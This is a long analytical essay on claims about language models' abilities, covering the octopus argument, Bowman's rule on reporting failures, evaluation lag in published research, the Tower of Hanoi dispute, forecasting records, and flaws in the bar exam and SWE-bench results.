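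The answer depends on the language. If every expression always has the same value, assertions are enough to work out which expressions are equivalent. Someone who learns that "2 + 3" equals "5" and that "4 + 1" equals "5" can tell that the two sums are equivalent, even if she doesn't know what a number is. But the value of "x + 1" depends on x, so it may equal 5 in one program and 9 in another. For some languages of this kind, Merrill and colleagues proved that no algorithm can be guaranteed to work out the equivalences, however many assertions it checks. Ordinary language is full of expressions whose value depends on context, such as "here" and "she".

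Bowman cites this paper in a footnote as showing limits on how closely a text-only model of the world can match the real one. The paper supports Bender and Koller more than it supports their critics, but it doesn't show what a given model will get wrong. An impossibility proof of this kind requires a program to be right in every case a language allows, including very strange ones. A program can fail that standard and still be right about nearly all the sentences people write. Merrill and colleagues discuss how their formal languages differ from natural ones.

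Michael's own essay contains a better answer to his argument. O can only listen, and a learner who never intervenes may mistake a coincidence for a cause. For instance, programmers choose which results to check, and if they all have the same habits, a model may learn those habits instead of the rules of Java. It will then make mistakes on unusual programs. O could go wrong in the same way when bears suddenly matter, because they hardly ever came up in what it heard. If this objection is right, a text-only model should be weakest in situations unlike those people usually write about.

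Michael also doubts that a language model treats facts differently from other claims. Its training text includes what encyclopedias report, what people commonly believe and what the news claims. Much of this is true, but the task of predicting text doesn't separate true claims from false ones, so developers who build products on the model have to define what counts as a fact. Those who need facts should worry about this whether or not the model understands language.

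### Meaning as a matter of roles

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that meaning arises largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. On this view, a person knows what "widow" means because she connects it correctly with marriage and death, which she could do without ever having met a widow. Piantadosi and Hill think language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this sense.

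If they are right, one would have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings, because its training data cannot settle the question. Bender and Koller instead look only at the training data and conclude that the model cannot have meanings.

The best answer on Bender and Koller's behalf is that there is more to meaning than the roles concepts play in relation to one another. Suppose O's concepts relate to one another exactly as A's do, so that it "knows" that bears are larger than dogs, eat fish and can outrun people. If it came ashore, it still could not tell which animal in front of it was the bear. Their definition of meaning also covers words for things that don't exist, because it allows speakers to have intentions about abstract worlds as well as the real one.

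Both sides can therefore be right about O, since they use "meaning" for different things. But conceptual role matters more for predicting what a model can do in text. If O's concepts related to one another as A's do, O could tell A that she cannot outrun the bear, and O's inability to point to the bear would not leave her any worse off.

### Bender and Bubeck

Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI debated the question in public on March 25, 2025, at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck had earlier worked at Microsoft and was lead author on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an enthusiastic study of GPT-4. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), the moderator, Eliza Strickland of *IEEE Spectrum*, asked them whether large language models really understand or only mimic their training data.

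Bender said language models do not understand. She argued that people use context and cues from the speaker as well as words, while a model learns only from the form of the words. A chatbot's text makes sense to us, she said, because we interpret it. She called the claim that such models understand extraordinary, and said it needs extraordinary evidence, including access to the training data. In her view, putting text in and getting sensible text out tests only how closely the system models its training data, though it may look like reasoning.

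Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He described models going from high-school mathematics to problems that no person can solve alone, but he did not base his argument on benchmarks. He thought people could judge understanding only by talking with a system and probing how deep it can go. He also suggested that they ask whether a chatbot had helped *them* understand something.

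Bender and Bubeck agreed on more than the title of the event suggests. Neither accepted benchmark scores as proof of understanding. Both disliked the term "artificial intelligence", Bender because she sees the systems as automation, and Bubeck because he thinks they are intelligent in a different way from people. Both thought it unwise to talk about chatbots as if they were people, though Bender objected more strongly.

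Bubeck's suggestion is a poor test of understanding, because a good encyclopedia would pass it, but it is a sensible test of usefulness, which is what most people who pay for a chatbot care about. By the end, he called understanding a continuum and said that models were both parrot and spark. Bender's definition rules this out for a text-only model.

Bender is right that if a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't check whether a model worked out an impressive answer or had seen it in training. But "modeling the training data" can mean two different things. A student who memorizes a page of sums has modeled the page, and so has a student who learns from it how to add, but only the second can answer sums that weren't on the page. When a model correctly answers questions written after its training ended, it must be doing something more like what the second student does, whether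 or not we call that understanding.

She also asked for stronger evidence that models understand than that they don't. That is reasonable if the question is about meaning as she and Koller define it, since she has an argument for her answer. But if a listener takes "they don't understand" to mean that chatbots will fail at some task, Bowman's rule of equal standards requires evidence about that task.

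### Pictures, ratings and running code

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone. In the talk reproduced on Bender's slides, they urge researchers to build datasets that connect language to reality or to interaction with people, because models trained on these "don't have to learn from form alone."

Developers have since done several things of this kind, mostly to make better products. For example, they train models on pictures with captions, which link the word "coconut" to what a coconut looks like. With this training, O could tell a coconut from a mango, which is the simplest part of the test it would fail on land.

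Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Sometimes people compare two answers, and the developers train the model toward the one people preferred. Those choices give the model some information about what people wanted when they asked, which is close to what Bender and Koller mean by intent. In other cases the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model is rewarded if the program works. The reward depends on what the program does, which is information the Java example left out. Training on the results of its own attempts can also teach the model that a pattern in people's code was only a habit.

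How much these additions supply is debatable. Bender's own evidence casts some doubt on pictures, since children do not learn a language from television alone, even though it shows them pictures along with speech. Captioned photographs might fall short in the same way, because nobody is there to notice what the learner is looking at. But this evidence is about children, and a model may manage with captions because it sees far more of them than any child could. Preferences are also weak evidence about intent, because a person may prefer an answer that merely sounds right.

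A modern chatbot doesn't need direct experience of everything it discusses, any more than people do. Bender and Koller argue that once people have learned a language, they can use it without sharing a situation with the writer. A hiker who has never seen a bear can learn from a leaflet how to behave if she meets one, because she already knows what teeth, running and large animals are. Whether a chatbot can use the leaflet as well as she can depends on how much its other training has taught it about such things, and researchers can only find out by testing it.

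## When can a reported failure be trusted?

A test can be careful and still mislead people who hear only that "language models" failed it. Bowman therefore proposed a rule of thumb for researchers who describe a failure and for reviewers who read about one. They should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the current state of the art in that area; and
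3. whether someone deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

The rule would have changed many of the claims he criticizes. For example, "Language models ignore negation" might become "BERT and RoBERTa got sentences with negation wrong in a test made of examples that had fooled them". The second version is duller, but readers are unlikely to take it as a finding about every language model.

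The second item is the hardest to apply. Bowman doesn't define "significantly", and the answer can change between the day an author submits a paper and the day it appears. Authors can reduce this problem by giving the model's exact version and the date of the test, which stay true however long publication takes.

Bowman deliberately left successes out of the rule. He explains in a footnote that researchers are likely to reproduce a success on purpose with each new generation of models, and unlikely to reproduce a failure. A company releasing a new model wants it to do at least as well as the last one on well-known tests, so people soon notice if the new model does worse. Few people have a similar reason to return to a test that a model failed five years ago. An old success is therefore more likely than an old failure to hold for today's models.

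A claim of success can be wrong from the start. Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation was misleading because of how the team tested its system, and repeating the test on a newer system would not have exposed the problem. Bowman accepts that a corresponding rule for claims of success could help.

Bowman's other remedies are more general. Better benchmarks would give people firmer grounds for believing good scores. Software that made it easy to rerun old analyses on new models would let researchers study a model's faults sooner after its release, and leaderboards could automate much of that work. He also wants researchers to get better at forecasting, so that they can check surprising claims against earlier forecasts and prepare tests for abilities that models don't yet have.

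### Why authors run down earlier systems

The rule doesn't depend on why authors underclaim, which is disputed. A reader who challenged Bowman's explanation blamed self-promotion and careless citation, and added that academics keep citing even retracted papers for years. Bowman conceded on the Alignment Forum that his explanation was too kind to some authors.

Another reader gave the example of Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments. Its developers had announced that it scored 91 percent on their new dataset while GPT-3 scored 52 percent, about what guessing would get. According to the reader, GPT-3 got that score with no examples to learn from and an unusual question format. With a better prompt and a few examples, it scored about 84 percent, which the abstract did not mention. That would reduce Delphi's lead from 39 points to 7, even though Delphi had learned from far more examples.

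The abstract left out how much the result depended on the way Delphi's developers asked the questions. Bowman's rule would not have caught this omission, because the developers named GPT-3, one of the most capable language models of the time, and the reader did not accuse them of choosing questions to trick it.

Bowman gave three reasons for having focused on hype anyway. He lacked space, and he had to scold a lot of researchers, who were more likely to keep reading if he assumed good motives. He also pointed out that a growing share of NLP papers, perhaps already a majority, analyzed models or built datasets instead of presenting new models. Their authors had no rival system to promote, though he thought they had other incentives to underclaim.

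The growth of such work is Bowman's best defense, since the BERT studies he sampled from NAACL were of this kind. But it does not show that the researchers were worried about hype. A paper about a fault in "language models" sounds more important than one about a fault in BERT, and that may have been enough reason for them to word their claims broadly.

### Models that outsiders can't inspect

Some researchers have a principled reason for not testing the newest models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model closed, so outsiders could not examine its workings or training data. Anna Rogers, an NLP researcher who had commented on a draft of Bowman's paper, objected to treating such a model as a baseline, meaning a system that every new paper must include for comparison. In "Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines", which Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, she argued that researchers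 cannot meaningfully study closed models. She proposed a rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

Bender raised the problem of secret training data in her debate with Bubeck. A company may also change or withdraw a closed model before anyone can repeat a test.

Rogers's rule is compatible with Bowman's. Hers limits which systems reviewers can require authors to test, while under his, authors should acknowledge how the system they tested compares with the best. A researcher could follow both by testing only open models, naming them, and adding that GPT-4 scores much higher on similar tasks. Rogers gives authors a good reason not to test GPT-4, but that reason doesn't justify writing that "language models cannot" do something when they tested only weaker models.

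Under this compromise, an author who says how far an open model is behind a closed one may have to rely on scores that outsiders can't reproduce, which Rogers distrusts. And if independent researchers all kept to open models, only the companies would be left to document the failures of the systems that most people use, and skeptics would have the most reason to regret that.

### How far published tests lag behind

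Bowman's evidence that published tests lag behind the best models came from a handful of papers in 2021. Two much larger studies have since found that the gap is growing.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, most often in medicine. They then compared the best model in each paper with the most capable one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

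The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model one major version later. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. About 9 percent of the papers from 2025 tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022.

The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers say when the test took place. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. Either the assumed dates are often too late, which would exaggerate the gap, or researchers who record the date also tend to choose better models.

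Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Bowman's rule is meant to prevent this fault, which seems to be normal practice.

But much of this may not be underclaiming. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but their results did not establish such a difference, so they don't support the suspicion that authors pick weak models to report failures. Still, the delay weakens negative claims more than positive ones. If a model from 2023 passed an exam, the models of 2026 would probably pass it too, but if it failed, a reader can't tell how the newer models would do.

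No one reran the old tests on newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a result isn't less accurate just because the model tested was behind the frontier.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Where they could, they measured the delay between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication. The average delay rose from about four months to eighteen.

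The most rigorous studies tested some of the most outdated models. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Of the trials that named a model, 62 percent tested one from a discontinued family, and only half identified the version. A doctor who looks for the strongest evidence may therefore read about a model that she can no longer use or whose version was not reported.

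Bowman had granted that good analysis takes time, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the delay on the choice of model. They point out that among studies of model families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies. This evidence is weak because only 22 trials are in that group, and each study seems to have been counted as using a recent release of the family it names, so a slow trial of the first GPT-4 could look up to date. When the researchers assumed that every study had used the earliest release, the delay grew about twice as fast.

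Old studies are still worth keeping. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. The sample was not random, but the audit sensibly recommends keeping old results as dated measurements and updating only the claims that depend on what the best systems can do now.

### Instructions, practice and settings

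GPT-3's two scores on the Delphi dataset show how much a result can depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, examples and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Many newer models can also write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2 percent of full papers testing such models, and 2.2 percent of abstracts, reported which setting the researchers had used.

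Even careful authors often omit the exact prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 97 percent gave the model's version but only 49 percent gave the exact prompt. Authors evidently find it easier to report the version, which is the first item on Bowman's list, than the prompt, which he left out. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors that covers how the model was set up as well as which model was used.

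They also illustrate how small handicaps could compound. Suppose each of nine choices, such as the prompt or the lack of tools, leaves a model with 95 percent of the performance it would otherwise have. If the effects are independent, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent, of its performance. In practice the choices interact, and a good one can make up for a bad one, so this isn't an estimate for any real model.

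The best way to avoid blaming every failure on the prompt, a danger Michael had recognized, is to match each claim about a model to the conditions under which it was tested. A hospital whose doctors will type short questions needs to know how a model handles short questions, and a failure there matters even if an expert could have gotten the right answer with a different prompt. But that failure would not show that the model lacks the medical knowledge.

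Comparisons with people raise a similar problem. Experimenters usually explain a task to their volunteers and often let them practice. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen criticized a comparison in which people had received instructions and practice that the models lacked. If people score higher in such a test, the preparation may be the reason. A fairer test would give the model the same instructions and a few worked examples. No test can make the comparison quite equal, though, because a model has read far more text than any volunteer.

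Poor comparisons can also make models look better than they are. Kevin Wei and his co-authors reviewed 113 studies of human performance for *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons, including the common claim that a model is "super-human".

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

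In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported a failure that seemed to avoid most of these problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They used puzzles because a model may already have seen the questions in a mathematics benchmark. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. This suggested that the 2024 questions had been in the training data.

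The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, she first moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

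M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. The last column below assumes that a model needs about ten tokens, the pieces of text that it reads and writes, to write down one move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
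| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple sampled 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. Reasoning models began to break down at seven or eight, and beyond a size that varied by model, their accuracy fell almost to zero. They also wrote shorter reasoning as the puzzles became very hard, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. The team suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus discussed the results in the *Guardian* under a headline about "puzzles a child can do".

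The study followed Bowman's rule well, though it had problems that the rule doesn't address. The researchers named the models they tested, which were recent, and they did not select puzzles because a model had failed them.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found the most embarrassing flaw the same month. In another of the puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there. With the three-person boat the Apple team used, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the team included those cases and marked models wrong for not solving them.

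Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens on the Tower of Hanoi. The Apple team had allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, and the table shows that a complete answer for 13 disks would exceed that limit. He asked several models to write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported "very high accuracy". But he gave no exact figure and admitted he had run too few trials for a strong statistical result.

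Lawsen's own paper contained a serious mistake. It assumed that models must repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would make them run out of room at about seven disks, almost exactly where they failed. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, but a human reader of the draft had suggested this assumption. Other readers pointed out that models don't repeat the list. Lawsen's corrected limit was 12 or 13 disks, so a lack of room could not explain failures at eight.

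He then suggested that models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some unfinished answers, but it does not explain wrong moves made before a model stopped. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves required.

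In the revision, the researchers also dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, which nobody could solve. They maintained that their main findings stood, because most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. In their answer to critics, they described the larger river puzzles only as "less suitable" for testing planning.

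They rejected Lawsen's program as an answer to their question. They wrote that a teacher who sets an integral already knows the result and wants to see whether the student can work it out without software. That is reasonable if the aim is to study how models reason. But a person who needs the puzzle solved would be happy with the program, so a failure without tools is poor evidence of what a model can do for its users.

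The two results are more compatible than either side acknowledged. Models that can write the program can state the method, and the models Apple tested did no better when given the method. The difficulty seems to be carrying out a long series of steps without a mistake.

A small error rate can make accuracy appear to collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, independently, it will finish the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in about 73 percent of attempts (0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73). With eight disks it will finish in about 8 percent, and with ten almost never. A constant error rate does not fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. But near-zero accuracy on long puzzles does not by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning.

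In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and continued from where the model had stopped. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Having two copies of the model take turns produced worse results, and the pair often cycled through legal moves without finishing.

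When the river-crossing test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle, which the Apple team had kept as evidence of an early breakdown. That failure was therefore specific to particular models rather than a general limit of reasoning models in 2025.

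The kind of model matters on the Tower of Hanoi too. In a case from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B, answering without extended reasoning, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle and declared it finished at step 63, although solving it takes at least 127 moves. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of eight-disk puzzles, which take about twice as many moves. Reporting only that "a language model" had failed would hide this large difference.

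The remaining failure is narrow. In mid-2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves without tools, even though Claude and Gemini could write a program to do it. An accountant who wanted one of those models to apply one rule to 300 invoices would have had good reason to ask it for a program, and to test a newer model before assuming it had the same weakness.

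## Which error has been larger since 2022?

Since 2022, forecasts of language models' benchmark scores have mostly been too low, sometimes by a wide margin. Claims about what those scores mean for people who use the models have a much more mixed record, and some well-known ones were too high. A single failure, even a carefully reported one, can't show whether people usually rate language models too low or too high, because it concerns one model and one task.

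### Whose mistakes to count

The best evidence is a dated prediction with a known outcome, because its author can't adjust it afterwards. Published claims that others have rechecked are also useful, although people tend to recheck claims they already doubt.

Either side can appear to win this argument by listing only the other's mistakes. A critic of the skeptics could start with Bender and Koller's mistake about sums, and a skeptic could start with Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation. Neither list, however long, would show how often either side had been right.

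Forecasting contests avoid some of this problem because many people answer the same questions in advance and the organizers count every answer. But few of the forecasters are known as skeptics, and underclaiming in Bowman's sense concerns existing systems, so it doesn't include forecasts that turn out too low. The two errors are probably related, though, because someone who underestimates today's models will usually expect too little of next year's.

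### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, with prize money for accurate predictions. Two tested knowledge and reasoning: MATH, a set of competition problems his group had released, and MMLU, the exam-style test. The other two tested computer vision. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the predictions for 2022 with the results.

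| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected it to rise about 6 points, but it rose 43. In less than a year, models had almost reached the 52 percent that the forecasters expected in 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had been 90 percent sure of.

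Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded predictions from them, but he had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH seemed high, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for any model.

The size of the miss was partly due to luck. Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, appeared on June 30, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Minerva's developers had published a day later, the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But luck doesn't explain the following year's miss. The original forecast for June 2023 was 21 percent, and the record by then was 69.6 percent.

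Forecasters who had seen the first result did better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for the next year, and he later reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) that both results fell comfortably within his range. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. He also thought AI experts were doing better than he had expected. His low opinion of them had come from hallway conversations, whereas in the contest they had to write down numbers and could win a little money for being right. The people who volunteer for a contest may also be better informed than their colleagues. Still, the contrast between the conversations and the contest fits Bowman's complaint, which was about researchers' spoken and written claims that nobody scores.

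A larger contest in 2022 had 169 participants, including experts in a field and "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records on all kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score models reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
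| The score models reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score models reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Someone who gives an event a 9 percent chance has not made a mistake just because it happens. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a mistake, but they aren't independent, because a better model is likely to improve on all of these tests. The forecasters also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

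The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected, so a good record on those questions doesn't settle the larger dispute about catastrophe.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a top score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

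A reader's comment makes this result look less dramatic. The hard section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14 percent would have meant solving about two. Earlier models had already solved three different problems between them. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence that five years of progress had arrived at once.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast time horizons, a measure from the research organization METR of the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes at a set rate of success. At 80 percent success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster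 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase from 1.5 hours was more than four-fifths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

People who already expected rapid progress have made better predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. Half of them thought that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

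| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. It was too low, partly because some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

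Forecasts can be too optimistic even about capabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until their abilities surge, predicted faster progress than most forecasts did. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's writers, found that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted. This error is much smaller than the MATH forecasters' error, but the scenario's most dramatic predictions were not yet due.

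Even a dated prediction can be hard to score. In January 2026 the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that, after AI systems produced a flurry of new theorems, the blogger decided this prediction had clearly failed, but then checked and found the case more ambiguous. The blogger's forecast of METR's time horizon was easier to judge, and by early March it already looked too low.

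### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known claim about GPT-4 overstated the model's ability. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 ranked around the top 10 percent of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which lawyers in much of the United States must pass. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito reported that it scored 297. Arizona, which has a high pass mark, requires 273.

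Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the estimate placing GPT-4 at the 90th percentile relied on February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below other candidates. Tech Brew (2024) reported that the same score ranked at the 69th percentile in a recent July group. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 ranked at the 62nd percentile overall among first-time takers, and at the 42nd on the essays.

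The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*. If Martínez is right, the essays were slightly below average, but a law firm that believed the announcement would have expected an outstanding candidate.

But a score of 297 is still a pass, so anyone who cites the recheck as proof that GPT-4 could not pass the bar exam makes the opposite mistake.

### Novices in a laboratory

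Models also do well on biology benchmarks, and some people fear that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with these scores actually help beginners do laboratory work.

In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

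Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without models (6.6 percent).

The trial had so few successes that it could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

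Some of the other results favored the models. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

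The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models and people without them both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

The trial therefore supports the skeptics' warning that a benchmark score can overstate how much a model helps its users. It doesn't show that models are useless to novices, and it is weak evidence about models released since. "AI does not help beginners in the laboratory" would be the kind of claim Bowman wanted reviewers to catch.

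The trial also complicates one result in the survey about 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and the company did. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, and Epoch AI thinks that prediction held. Respondents had also doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI counts this as a mistake, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met OpenAI's standard for such help. But OpenAI's rating is a judgment about risk, while the trial measured what people managed to do with models older than GPT-5.2, so the rating and the trial's result can both be right.

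### Both errors in one coding test

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software. A model is given a bug report and the unfixed code, and writes a fix that hidden tests then check. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers had removed faulty problems from an older one, and companies widely used it to advertise new models. By February 2026 OpenAI no longer trusted it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

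The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One hidden test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Another problem described a single bug, but its tests also checked fixes for two more.

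OpenAI picked these 138 problems because o3 often failed them, and a model is more likely to fail a problem if the test is broken, so 59.4 percent probably overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

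OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its official fix word for word when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an option that the software's developers had added in a later release. The hidden tests required this option, but the problem did not mention it.

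Broken tests make models look worse than they are, and leaked answers make them look better. The audit does not show which effect was larger, so the 80.9 percent score could understate or overstate their skill. A skeptic who cited the remaining 19 percent as proof of what models can't do, or a company that advertised the 80.9 percent, would be relying partly on one of these flaws.

The one forecast about 2025 that was too high was 88 percent on this benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that bad problems were holding scores near 80 percent, because earlier analyses had found that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were bad. The audit suggests a higher share, so the forecasters may have been wrong about the test more than about the models. However, Epoch AI also found that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model. That is above the fair limit of 84 percent, as one would expect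 if some answers had leaked.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30 percent of its 731 public problems too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### One model, two scores

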